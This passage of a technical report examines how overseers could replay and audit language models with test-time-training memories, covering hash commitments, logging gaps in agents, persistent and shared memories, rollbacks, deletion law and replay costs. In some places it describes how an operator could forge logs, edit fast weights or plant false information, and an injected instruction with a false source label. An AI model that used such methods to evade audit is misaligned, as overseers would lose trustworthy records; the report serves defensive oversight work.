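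Their test with seeds protects the model's own tokens better. If the operator had to fix the seed in advance, only a few tokens are plausible at any position. But the seed doesn't determine what a user typed or a tool returned, so the overseer needs a record of those that the operator could not have changed afterwards.

A cryptographic hash, usually 32 bytes long, can provide one, because finding other data with the same hash is infeasible. By sending a hash to an outside party during the session, the operator commits to the data without revealing them. After each chunk, the server could compute

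$$h_i = H\big(h_{i-1},\, C_i,\, r_i,\, H(M_i)\big)$$

where $C_i$ stands for the chunk's tokens and settings, $M_i$ for the memory state and $r_i$ for a fresh random number. Since each hash includes the one before it, changing a single token would change all the later hashes. A session of 128K tokens produces 128 of them, or 4 KB, plus one for any unfinished chunk at the end.

The random number protects the user by preventing anyone who sees the hashes from testing guesses about a short conversation by hashing them. It also makes deletion possible, because once the operator erases the text and the random numbers, nobody can use the remaining hashes to confirm a guess.

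Hashing the memory as well as the tokens also reveals direct edits to the fast weights during the session. After such an edit, the tokens would still match their logged hash, but an exact replay would produce a memory whose hash differs from the logged one.

The hash of the memory is useful only with exact replay, because a difference of one bit gives a completely different string. With approximate replay, the overseer would have to compare the 32 projected numbers instead. The operator should then commit to the memory before learning the matrix $P$, since somebody who knew $P$ could make large changes that it maps to zero. The overseer would also have to request the full memory occasionally, to check that the 32 numbers came from it. The hash of the tokens would still work with approximate replay, because token IDs are whole numbers and rounding does not affect them.

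At one gigabyte per second, hashing the memory's 352 MB of fast weights would take about a third of a second per chunk, so an operator might prefer to hash the memory after every tenth chunk and the tokens after every chunk.

A hash proves that the operator had the data when they sent the hash, but not that the data is true. An operator could write a false log while the real session was running, process it on a second copy of the model and commit to the result. This would be much harder if users' apps received each hash along with the reply, because users could later ask the operator to reveal the data behind the hashes and check that it included their own messages. But the app has access only to what passes between the user and the model, so it could not confirm the web pages and tool results that the model read.

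## Agents with tools: inputs that never reach the log

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can use tools such as a browser or a database, read the results and decide what to do next. The results enter the model's context like any other text, and in a model with a TTT memory they also change the fast weights. Suppose an agent looks up a flight priced at $310, and the airline raises the price to $340 before an overseer replays the session. If the replay opened the page again, the model would read different tokens and build a different memory, even on hardware that rounds identically.

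Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, point out that fixing a random seed does not stop a web page or database row from changing. They suggest recording the tool outputs or running against a snapshot. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) separates a live rerun, which calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, which supplies frozen responses. A controlled replay needs a rule for handling tool calls that have no recorded response. Replaying a TTT memory avoids this problem because the log also fixes the model's own tokens, including its tool calls. The replay calls no tools and needs only the exact tokens that the model originally received from them.

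### Saved answers and rebuilt weights

Some agent software already records runs in great detail. ActiveGraph, which Yohei Nakajima presented in *The Log is the Agent* in May 2026, keeps an append-only log, meaning the program can add entries but never changes old ones. Each entry, or event, includes its content, a timestamp, the component that produced it and usually the earlier event that caused it. From these events, the program computes the agent's working state, a graph of objects and relations. Small routines react to changes in the graph, and their actions become new events. For example, when a company appears in the graph, one routine has a model write research questions about it, and another looks for answers.

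ActiveGraph files each model reply under a hash of the whole request, and each tool result under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. During replay, a request that matches a stored one gets the stored reply. In permissive mode, a request that no longer matches, perhaps because somebody edited a prompt, goes to the model as a new call. In strict mode, ActiveGraph reruns the routines, compares each new event with the recorded one, and reports an error at the first difference. This catches, for example, a routine that reads the system clock, which ActiveGraph forbids but cannot prevent in advance.

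The software comes with an example in which an agent researches three companies for an investor. The agent makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, producing 671 events, and two runs give identical logs. Because the model and tool replies all come from files supplied with the software, the example shows that everything around the model is deterministic but doesn't show that the model itself is.

Such a replay would restore the graph but leave a TTT memory at its starting weights, because serving a stored reply skips the gradient steps. To rebuild the memory, the overseer would have to run the model on all 103 calls, supplying the recorded tokens each time. The log would also have to tie each tool result to its place in the session, because if an agent reads a page twice and the page changes in between, both results have the same tool name and arguments.

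Other recorders for agents have the same limit. Chawla and Koul (2026) report in *Chronicle* that a full replay makes no model calls and was bit-identical in 20 repetitions. Their system can also serve part of a run from the record and execute the rest live, which they use to test new code against old failures. A TTT replay could likewise take the tool results from the record and run the model on them. *NovaFabric* (2026) has an "exact" replay mode that doesn't rerun anything. It reports whether the original run had a fixed environment and a seed for every call. An overseer therefore has to find out what a product's replay executes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also stores model replies, but it observes that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed does replay exactly, which is consistent with the batch-invariance tests.

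### One missing tool result

We can reuse the one-weight memory, with every key equal to 1, a step size of 0.5 and gradients averaged over chunks of two. Each update moves $w$ halfway to the average of the chunk's two values. In this session the memory receives the values 2, 4, 10, 6, 8, 4, 2 and 6, and the 10 is a tool result. If the log omits the 10 entirely, the later values move up one place in the replay and fall into different chunks. If the log records that something is missing, the replay can keep the place empty, as in the deletion experiments of Abdullah X.

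| Replay from | After chunk 1 | After chunk 2 | After chunk 3 | After chunk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complete log | 1.5 | 4.75 | 5.375 | 4.6875 |
| A log without the 10 | 1.5 | 4.25 | 3.625 | not yet full |
| A log with an empty place | 1.5 | 2.625 | 4.3125 | 4.15625 |

If the missing input's place is kept, the error is 2.125 after the second chunk and halves with every later update. In exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, so every later state is wrong. If the place is not kept, the error starts at 0.5 but grows to 1.75 one chunk later, because all the later chunks have the wrong contents too.

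In TTT-E2E, a missing tool result of 3,000 tokens would move every later chunk boundary by 952 tokens. A missing result of exactly 2,048 tokens would leave the boundaries in line but still change the gradients that follow, because the model predicts later text partly from what is still in its attention window. An agent's reply often repeats what the tool returned, so without the tool result the reply would be harder to predict and would probably produce a larger gradient than it did in the original session.

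A hash of the memory after every chunk would show which chunk has the missing input. In the example, the hashes match after the first chunk but not after the second, so the missing input belongs to the second. The hash doesn't reveal the missing value, which may be impossible to recover if the tool result came from a page that has since changed.

### What transcripts leave out

Operators often put a system prompt, a set of instructions users never see, before the conversation. Even logs meant for developers can lack its full text. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from coding agents on GitHub, includes jobs whose logs give the path and size of the prompt file but not its text. The system prompt may also change during a session. Brady (2026), *Springdrift*, describes an agent that ran for 23 days and received a new status report in its system prompt at every cycle, with the time, its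 pending work and its recent success rate. If the assembled text exceeded 8,000 characters, the program shortened or dropped the less important parts. The status report required no tool call, so a record of messages and tool calls would not include it.

Logs can easily omit the passages a model retrieves. When a model searches a user's files through OpenAI's service, the search call returns the passages it found only if the developer asks for them, according to OpenAI's *File search*. In *Evals API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports asking for the passages but always finding only the words "File search results:" in the logged search result. Prompts had over 10,000 tokens when the search had clearly worked and about 3,000 when it had failed, so the log probably lacked about 7,000 tokens of what the model read, enough for nearly seven updates at TTT-E2E's chunk size.

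A transcript can also contain text that the model did not read in that form. The coding agent in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) gets each new tool result in full, but deterministic rules shorten older results as its context fills up. The stored conversation keeps the full results. If the memory starts afresh with each model call, a replay has to use the shortened versions. If the memory lasts from call to call, the model may have written the full result into it first and the shortened one later. An overseer could reproduce the shortened versions by applying the same rules. If another model summarized the results instead, the log would have to include its summaries.

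Images and reasoning are often optional in the record. OpenAI's *Input Items*, a reference page for retrieving what went into a response, lists image addresses, screenshots and encrypted reasoning among the extra fields that a developer must request. Logging an address doesn't preserve the image, because the file at that address can change or disappear. The reasoning may also be missing from the model's later input, as in the chat format that drops earlier analysis between turns.

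Compaction replaces older context with something shorter when a session becomes too long. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version in which the server returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while the encrypted item replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. A customer who saves everything the service returns still can't replay such a session, because only OpenAI can decrypt that item.

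The record may not identify the model. Companies often send requests through a gateway, a program that chooses a provider and switches to another model if the first is unavailable. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) finds that the agent's transcript doesn't reliably show which model answered. The gateway's log does show the model, but not the session or task the request belonged to. An overseer would have to match the two records before loading any weights.

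Most of these gaps would close if the server logged its input just before the model processes it. By then the hidden prompt, the retrieved passages and the shortened results are all in one sequence of token IDs. For images, the server would also need to save the original files. But such a log wouldn't show where the text came from, so a sentence from a malicious web page would look the same as one from the user.

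### Auditing how text moves through an agent

In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, proposed records that would supply this missing information. They study the harness, meaning all the code that runs between model calls. It moves text between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world, and they identify eight kinds of transfer:

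- reading something from the outside world
- assembling the context
- compaction
- writing to long-term memory
- merging memories
- acting on the outside world
- rolling back to an earlier state
- delegating to another agent

At each transfer, the harness writes a record with hashes of the input and output text, labels for the text's source and trustworthiness, and the hash of the previous record. The full text stays in a separate store.

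They tested this on 240 multi-step runs, half of them sound and half with one fault inserted in each. The faults included an instruction hidden in outside text with a false source label, a user's restriction lost in compaction, and an old approval reused after a rollback. They compared their records with two kinds of ordinary log, one of which followed OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does.

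| Record used | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs flagged by mistake | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry events | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 | 20 of 120 |
| Transfer records, checked by fixed rules | 110 of 120 | 0 | 110 of 120 |
| Transfer records, with a model's help | 118 of 120 | 0 | 118 of 120 |

The fixed rules missed only cases where compaction reworded a restriction and lost its meaning but kept all names and identifiers. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the information about which pieces of text each output came from, the full system traced only 58 faults to the right step. The records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

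The detection rates are probably higher than an operator would see in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, and each fault involved a transfer that the records cover. They have not yet tested the system on live models in production. They also assume that the operator is honest and that nobody has tampered with the harness, so an overseer who doubts the operator would still need hashes sent to an outside party.

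For replay, such records would mainly help check whether the log is complete. If a hash matches nothing in the stored text, something is missing. Only the store can supply the text itself, and there may be no other copy of a screenshot if the screen has since changed. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand transfers take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with half a megabyte for the records.

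They also describe a fault that can occur when an agent abandons a line of action. The harness removes those turns from the conversation, but the server may keep the attention keys and values computed from them. In an experiment they cite, this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The fast weights of a TTT memory could retain abandoned turns in the same way, for much longer than an attention window lasts. The final conversation lacks those turns, so the log has to include the abandoned tokens and show whether the rollback also restored the memory.

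### Training text that the model writes itself

The memory described so far learns from text in the model's context, but some designs train it on other text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* suggests that a model could write its own training text, such as a filtered or rephrased version of the current chunk or a review of earlier ones. This might keep worthless input out of the memory, but the paper doesn't test the idea. Kaya and Rui (2026) do something similar for mathematics in *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, where the model generates practice data for a problem and trains on it before answering.

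Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, tested three kinds of training text in agents that update a small set of added weights every five steps: the agent's own latest message, what the environment returned, and a progress note from a separate model call. The progress note is the easiest to lose because it need not appear in the conversation. Their method also gives less weight to phrases that occurred in earlier training text, so the next update depends on all the previous training text as well as the weights, and a checkpoint has to include both.

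In other designs, the model chooses what to learn. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model marks up to eight passages of a long document that seem relevant to a question, then trains on those passages alone. If it marks none correctly, the program picks passages at random. On one reading test, a model scored 40.4% without training, 38.9% after training on random passages and 45.9% after training on passages chosen by a stronger model that had the answer. Two replays could therefore produce memories of different quality if they trained on different passages of the same document.

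In all these cases, the log must include the generated or selected text itself, because regenerating it from a seed would work only if rounding never changed a token. For random choices that leave no tokens, such as which passages the program picked, the log must include either the seed or the result.

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, come closest to replaying a TTT-E2E session. They found that letting the model learn from its own output for about 100 chunks made it much worse at predicting human writing. To find out why, they saved a degraded text and ran it twice through another copy of a model with a nominal 125 million weights, starting from the same state each time, first with memory updates off and then with them on. Compared with a control, the text raised the loss on human writing by 1.606 with updates off and by 3.874 with them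 on. An overseer could use the same comparison to separate a text's effect through attention from its effect on the memory.

Their replay was not exact. When they fed recorded tokens to the model instead of generating them, the logits differed by up to 0.1875. The output probabilities differed only slightly on average, with a KL divergence of 0.000287. They did not report how far the fast weights differed.

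The proposed remedy adds another input to the log. Before keeping an update, the program checks whether the updated memory predicts a separate passage of human writing at least as well as the old one. At the smallest model size, it kept 22 of 936 updates. A replay needs that passage and should also have the recorded decision, because when the two memories' losses on it are almost equal, rounding could turn an acceptance into a rejection.

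### Memory writes that produce no text

A model can also write to its memory without generating any tokens. In *Memoir*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) built a very small model (about 82,000 weights) that passes its activations through the same block several times before answering, which they call pondering. In one version, every pass writes to the fast weights, using a key, a value and a write strength computed from the current activations. In the other, the model only reads its memory while pondering and writes between forward passes.

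The task was to recall values stored under similar keys. After 240 training steps, the version that wrote while pondering recalled 52.0% of the values and the other version recalled 65.6%, averaged over 12 pairs of runs. After 960 steps, both recalled everything. Writing while pondering slowed learning on this task, though perhaps only because that version made about seven times as many writes. Jaber and Jaber did not run a comparison that would separate the effect of the writes' timing from the effect of their number.

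The pondering procedure involves no random choices, so the original input is enough to replay these writes. The model repeats the same passes and recomputes the same keys and values. The one weak point is the stopping rule, which ends pondering at each position once a computed probability passes a threshold. If two runs round differently near the threshold, one may make an extra write. Logging the number of passes would let the replay stop at the same point.

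The transcript might show only a question and a one-word answer, even if the model updated its memory several times in between. Only a replay would reveal those updates.

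## Memory kept between sessions: Hope and other persistent designs

Most published TTT memories last for one document or one session. Feng and colleagues' pseudocode for In-Place TTT resets the fast weights to their starting values at every document boundary, and TTT-E2E does the same. An overseer can rebuild such a memory from a single session's log. If the operator saves the memory after one session and loads it into the next, the log of the later session is no longer enough to rebuild it.

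Let $S_n$ stand for the memory state after session $n$, $\log_n$ for that session's log, and $F$ for the whole procedure of running a log through the model. Then

$$S_n = F(S_{n-1}, \log_n)$$

and so $S_3 = F(F(F(S_0, \log_1), \log_2), \log_3)$. To rebuild $S_3$, the overseer needs all three logs, or a trusted copy of an earlier state and every log since then.

In the one-weight memory with keys of 1 and a step size of 0.5, each update moves $w$ halfway to the new value. Suppose the first session stores 8 and the second stores 2. The weight goes from 0 to 4 in the first session and then to 3 in the second. An overseer who has only the second log and starts from 0 gets 1 instead of 3, and can't tell from the replay that the result is wrong.

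How far back the logs must go depends on how quickly the memory loses old content. If the slowest-decaying ParaTTT layer, which keeps 99.8% of its accumulated changes per token, carried its memory between sessions, decay alone would reduce an earlier session to less than 0.01% of its original strength after 5,000 tokens. An overseer could then start the replay from almost any state and soon come close to the right one. A memory meant to last for months can't decay that quickly, so the designs that retain content longest have the greatest need for old logs.

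State carried over from earlier sessions may leave no trace in the new session's log. The system in *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) keeps a running average of the model's internal state for each topic a user has discussed. When a session starts, it copies the average for the dominant topic into the model. By the paper's theorem, this is equivalent to having the model read a condensed history, but the model reads no tokens that a log could record. A replay log for such a system must therefore record which state was loaded, for example by its hash.

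*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) follows the recursion almost exactly. The system updates a fixed-size state once per session, and a separate network turns that state into changes to the model's weights. Since the state cannot hold every name and date, the system also searches the stored sessions for relevant passages and gives them to the model. An overseer would have to log those passages, and an operator who wanted to delete a session would have to remove it from both the state and the stored sessions.

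### What Hope keeps, and for how long

Google's Hope is probably the best-known attempt to give a model memory that lasts longer than one context. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn et al., 2025) describes ordinary TTT as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns is lost when the context ends. It proposes spreading the memory over parts that change at different rates.

The first of Hope's two main components is a version of the Titans memory in which small networks produce the keys, values, step sizes and decay rates. These networks also change as the model reads, so the memory state includes all their weights. Only the projection that makes the queries stays fixed.

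The second component, the continuum memory system, is a chain of MLP blocks. Block $\ell$ waits until it has seen $C_\ell$ tokens, then takes one step with all their gradients:

$$\theta^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \theta^{(\ell)} - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(\ell)}; x_t)$$

Blocks with a small $C_\ell$ adapt quickly and lose old content quickly, and blocks with a large $C_\ell$ hold it longer.

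How long the memory lasts depends on the variant. In the nested variant, each block's starting values are learned at the next slower level, and the block resets to them when its own context ends. Anything that has not reached the slower level by then is lost. The formulas for the other two variants, which arrange the blocks in sequence or side by side, don't include this reset.

The experiments test retention over long inputs. After fine-tuning on the task, Hope answered questions well about texts of 10 million tokens. In another test, models learned two unfamiliar languages one after the other and then translated from both. A standard model scored much lower than when it learned each language separately, while a Hope model with three extra memory levels almost matched those separate scores. None of the main experiments saves the memory at the end of a session and resumes from it later. Behrouz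 and colleagues write that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network of limited size has to lose something to make room for new information.

If an operator did carry Hope's memory between sessions, the different update rates would complicate every checkpoint. *HOPE*, a Hugging Face page, describes an unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million weights, whose blocks update every 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The table shows the state of the blocks after a first session of 1,500 tokens.

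| Block updates every | Updates so far | Tokens waiting for the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 2 | 476 |
| 1,024 tokens | 1 | 476 |
| 2,048 tokens | 0 | 1,500 |

If the counts carry over, the slowest block first changes 548 tokens into the second session, and that update combines gradients from both sessions. A checkpoint saved between the two must include the counts and the gradients collected so far. If it held only the block's weights, the overseer would lose the first session's contribution to the slowest block. According to the same page, no official code or weights exist for Hope, so outsiders can't yet test this on the original.

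According to Behrouz and colleagues, knowledge that one of Hope's blocks has lost may survive in another and return through the learned starting values. This helps the model keep what it has learned, but it would also make a planted falsehood harder to remove, because the falsehood could return the same way after an operator had cleared the faster blocks.

### In-Cell Learning: a released model that keeps changing

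*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for updating a released model many times without altering the file that people tested and approved. The method relies on quantization, which saves space by storing each weight as one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values include 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so training can move a weight from 0.2 to 0.23 and it will still round to 0.2. The method keeps every change inside these intervals, so rounding the updated weights returns the original file. It stores the changes in a separate file, called a fill, and subtracting the fill also restores the released model exactly.

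This is training on chosen material between periods of use, not TTT during a conversation, but each update starts from the result of the last, so it follows the same recursion. In the main test, the team taught an 8-billion-weight model six tasks in sequence, in two runs with different random seeds. They mixed samples from earlier tasks into the training for each new one and re-quantized the model after every second task.

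By the end, the model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But it learned less from each new task, and recall of the newest one fell from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other. In a separate comparison, the mixed-in samples raised retention of the first task after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%.

In both runs, all 6.9 billion constrained weights rounded back to the expected codes at each of the six checks. In a smaller model that the team never re-quantized, one weight in 1.4 billion left its interval at the sixth update.

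This check is exact and requires no log, but it verifies only the base model, not the memory. Any fill that stays inside the intervals will pass, including one trained on material the operator never recorded. To find out where a fill came from, an overseer would still have to repeat the logged training. The log would have to show which earlier samples went into each update, because those samples are inputs too. Reusing samples also complicates deletion, since a document from the first task may have entered the weights again in the third and fifth.

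Re-quantizing makes room for new learning by writing the fill into a new base file. Across the team's recipes, this changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the stored codes and lowered scores on a set of general tests by an average of 0.80 points. Afterwards, subtraction recovers only the new file, so an operator who wants to return to an older version must have kept a copy.

### A memory replayed across segment boundaries

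During training, the robot model of Tan and colleagues carries its memory from one segment of 12 decisions to the next and repeats the last write at each break. Their test requires the order and timestamps of entries to match exactly and the rest to agree numerically, but they report no measurement of either. The test is therefore useful as a specification but isn't evidence that replay works.

When the robot is in use, the memory resets at the start of every attempt at a task. During the attempt, the robot can also adjust a second set of weights by comparing the forces it predicted with the forces it measured. The robot uses a reading only if it arrives before the movement step ends and its timestamp falls within the preceding 8 milliseconds. An overseer would therefore need each reading's arrival time as well as its value. The prediction starts from random noise, so the log must include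 the noise, its seed or the saved intermediate result from which the program computes the update.

### Several sessions writing to one memory

In the examples so far, each session ended before the next began. But if a company gave all its employees an assistant with one shared memory, two conversations could change the same weights at once. Suppose the one-weight memory starts at 0, session A stores 8 and session B stores 2.

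| What the server does | Final $w$ |
|---|---|
| Writes A, then B | 3 |
| Writes B, then A | 4.5 |
| Computes both updates at $w = 0$, then adds both | 5 |
| Computes both at $w = 0$, and B's result overwrites A's | 1 |

The two session logs are the same in all four cases, so the operator needs a master log that puts every write in a single order and records which version of the memory the server used to compute it. Sessions also read from the memory, and what they read affects later activations and writes, so each session's log must record when the session switched to a newer version. Timestamps from different machines are a poor substitute for the master log's ordering because the machines' clocks may disagree.

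Replay order already matters in systems that store memories as text. *ReplayLens* (2026) found that restoring the same events in a different order could leave an agent with a different memory. A buffer that drops its oldest entries when full kept different events depending on the order in which they arrived, and sorting events by when they occurred avoided this. Sorting events afterward would work for fast weights only if the original server had applied its updates in the same sorted order.

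*L3M* (2026) describes a safeguard for a single agent. Only one process may write to the log, and that process numbers each record and saves it before the action the record authorizes can begin. The simulator in *SenWorld* (2026) orders simultaneous events by type and then by ID. A server for a shared TTT memory could use either approach, although a single writer might become a bottleneck if thousands of sessions reached a chunk boundary at about the same time.

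If users share one memory, the overseer would have to process everybody's conversations to rebuild the memory that one person used, even with a perfect master log. Giving each user a separate memory avoids this. The system in *User as Engram* (2026) applies a user's weight edits at the start of a request and removes them at the end. In a test with 30 users and a small model, each step took a median of 2.2 milliseconds, and the median request took 23.2 milliseconds. The drawback of separate memories is that the model can't use what it learns from one user to help another.

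### Upgrades, branches and rollbacks

A memory that lasts for a year will probably outlive the model that created it. After an upgrade, $F$ is a different function, so the recursion needs a version number:

$$S_n = F_{v_n}(S_{n-1}, \log_n)$$

Here $v_n$ is the version that ran session $n$. The overseer needs every version since the starting state, with its kernels and settings, and possibly hardware that can still run them.

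The old fast weights may also be useless in the new model. Suppose the old model gives a fact the key 1 and the memory holds $w = 4$, so recall returns 4. If the new model gives the same fact the key 2, recall returns 8. Running all the old logs through the new model can fix this by creating a new memory of the same conversations, but it doesn't show what the old memory contained. An overseer investigating an incident from before the upgrade still needs the old version.

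*RPMem* (2026) stores memory in a form that different models can read through their own decoders. Across 28 combinations of models and settings, reusing the learned components gave an average score of 89.64%, compared with 75.97% for components trained from scratch with the same budget. Some tests also replaced the model partway through a user's history and continued to update the memory. A replay across such a switch needs the decoder versions and the exact point of the switch.

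Operators can also copy a memory and let the copies develop separately. The sessions then form a tree. To rebuild a copy, the overseer needs only the logs on the path to it from the starting state. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, expects at least as many models as users if individual use changes the weights. He points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that regulators may then want to examine individual copies, which could intrude on users' privacy. Replay would let regulators examine a copy without watching it continuously, but they would have to read the user's conversations.

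The essay *era of continual learning* distinguishes updating one user's weights from pooling many users' changes into the main model. Pooling joins branches of the tree. Suppose two copies start at $w = 4$, one stores 8 and reaches 6, and the other stores 2 and reaches 3. Their average is 4.5. A single memory that stored both values in turn would end at 4 or 5.5, so replaying the two logs in either order would not reproduce the pooled memory. The log must also record the merge, including its parents and the rule that combined them.

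A rollback returns the memory to an earlier checkpoint, perhaps because someone has planted false information. As with abandoned turns within a session, the log has to keep the abandoned sessions and record the rollback. Without those sessions, an overseer could rebuild the present memory but not the one that led to the rollback. *L3M* keeps such records for text. Its rewinds change the model's input but leave the older records in place.

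Rolling back a shared memory also removes everything useful that it stored after the checkpoint. Subtracting only the bad update usually gives the wrong result, because later updates depend on it and have to run again. In the example that stores 8 and then 2, the first update adds 4 and the final weight is 3. Subtracting the 4 gives −1, while a memory that had never stored the 8 would hold 1. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes memory in weights as lacking a way to trace a behaviour to one update and undo it without replaying the whole history.

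### Erasing a user's log

If a user asks a company to delete all their conversations and the company erases the logs, the fast weights still reflect what the user wrote, as does every later state of a shared memory. The overseer can no longer rebuild any of those states from the starting weights, because replay requires the deleted tokens.

The company could make the weights match the records again by returning to a checkpoint from before the deleted user's first session and replaying everyone else's sessions, as in the deletion experiments of Abdullah X. Other users' logs may still contain things the model said because of what the deleted user wrote. If each user has a separate memory, the company can delete the user's weight edits and log together, because nobody else's memory depends on them.

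Some designs remove information on a schedule. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, trained a small controller with 2 million weights to select which facts about a user the model should store in its weights, how deeply and for how long. They tested the model by requesting a fact while it was valid and again after it expired, when the model should decline to answer. The controller achieved 86% of an oracle's performance. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) recommends a similar test after a deletion request, to check that the model no longer uses the fact and that unrelated behaviour is unchanged. Passing such a test does not prove that the fact was deleted, because a model can decline to state a fact that its weights still contain.

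European law gives operators reasons both to delete logs and to keep them. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent that the processing relied on. The right has exceptions, including one for data that a company must process to meet a legal obligation.

The EU's AI Act creates such obligations for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. These systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (RGPD, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers,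 the organisations that use the systems (aai-institute, *record keeping*).

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Ordinary writes to a TTT memory probably don't count as a design change if the update rule stays the same, but the question is open.

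The GDPR makes an exception for legal obligations, and Article 19 of the AI Act makes one for data protection law, so neither law alone determines what happens to a particular log. The two may conflict less in practice than they appear to, because Article 12 of the AI Act requires traceability suited to the system's purpose, which may not mean keeping every token. A record of times, versions and decisions might satisfy Article 12 but be useless for replay. These logging rules also apply only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary chat assistant may not be one.

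Replay also requires keeping logs for much longer than the legal minimum. If an operator deletes each log after six months, the logs from the first 18 months of a two-year-old memory will be gone, even if no user ever asked for anything to be erased.

### What a checkpoint can replace

A checkpoint lets the operator delete earlier logs and still offer replay from that point on. If the overseer trusts a saved $S_k$, the later logs are enough to rebuild any later state. How often to save one depends mainly on the storage and compute required. If several sessions are running, the checkpoint must also include their unfinished chunks and attention caches, or the operator must wait until no session is active to save it.

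An overseer cannot tell from the checkpoint how the memory reached $S_k$, since different logs can produce the same weights. The overseer can question the model with that memory and test how it behaves, but cannot find out which conversation the model learned something from or whether somebody edited the weights directly. If the checkpoint contains planted information, every later replay will reproduce it exactly.

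An operator could reduce this problem by having an independent auditor replay the old logs before the operator deletes them. The auditor would start from the previous checkpoint, confirm that the replay produces the new one, run any tests that need the text and sign the new checkpoint's hash. After the operator erased the logs, a later overseer would know that the memory had come from real records under the stated update rule. But the overseer could not use those records to investigate new questions, such as whether a particular web page had caused a behaviour that nobody noticed until a year later. The operator might also have to delete the checkpoint, because it still contains traces of what the users whose logs were erased had written, and whether such traces count as personal data is disputed.

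## The price of replay: a worked budget for one month of sessions

Nobody seems to have run a replay service for TTT memories, so this budget is an illustrative estimate based on published speeds and prices. It assumes an assistant running on the 760-million-weight version of TTT-E2E that handles 10,000 sessions a month of 100,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total.

### Computing time

According to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, this model prefills 1,000 tokens in 0.0086 seconds on one H100, a common data-centre GPU. At that speed, replaying a 128K-token session takes about 1.1 seconds, and the whole month takes about 2.4 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports hourly H100 rental prices of $2.74 in transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those prices, the month's replay would cost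 between $6.50 and $8.50.

Storing the log costs even less. At four bytes per token, the log takes up 4 GB. The standard rate in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* works out to two cents per gibibyte per month, so the total is about 7 cents a month. Saving the fast weights after every chunk instead would take about 340 TB and cost roughly $6,400 a month.

Assuming for simplicity that computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 25 GPU-hours for the month ($69), and one with 70 billion about 220 GPU-hours ($600). The estimate for 70 billion is a long extrapolation, because the largest TTT-E2E model so far has about 3 billion weights. A model that size also doesn't fit on one H100 at 16 bits per weight, so several GPUs would have to exchange data during the replay. According to the TTT-E2E paper, standard tools can divide the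 fast weights among GPUs, but the paper has no timings for a 70-billion-weight model.

### Parallel within a chunk, serial between chunks

Replay can take less time than the original session because the log already contains the model's replies. When the model wrote them, it had to finish each token before starting the next. A replay can process all 1,024 tokens of a chunk together, and according to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill throughput is often three to five times decode throughput. In TTT-E2E, generating a long reply takes the time for ordinary decoding plus the time to prefill the same tokens, which covers the memory updates, while replay takes only the prefill time.

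This saving disappears if prefill and decode round differently and the overseer wants an exact match, because the replay then has to process the model's replies one token at a time. If the model wrote a quarter of the month's tokens and decoding takes three to five times as much GPU time per token as prefill, the total rises to between 1.75 and 2.25 times the original estimate, or 4.2 to 5.4 GPU-hours.

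Even that assumes the overseer decodes many sessions at once. If it decodes one session alone, the GPU must read all the weights for every token, which takes an H100 about half a millisecond at 16 bits per weight. A chunk would then take about half a second, over 50 times as long as prefilling it. Kernels that give the same bits in both modes avoid the problem, but they run slower, as already described for servers.

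The chunks must run in order, as in any nonlinear memory, because each chunk's gradient depends on the weights left by the previous one. Smaller chunks mean more sequential steps, with less work for the GPU in each. The TTT-E2E paper reports that chunks below 1K tokens used the hardware so poorly that experiments became difficult.

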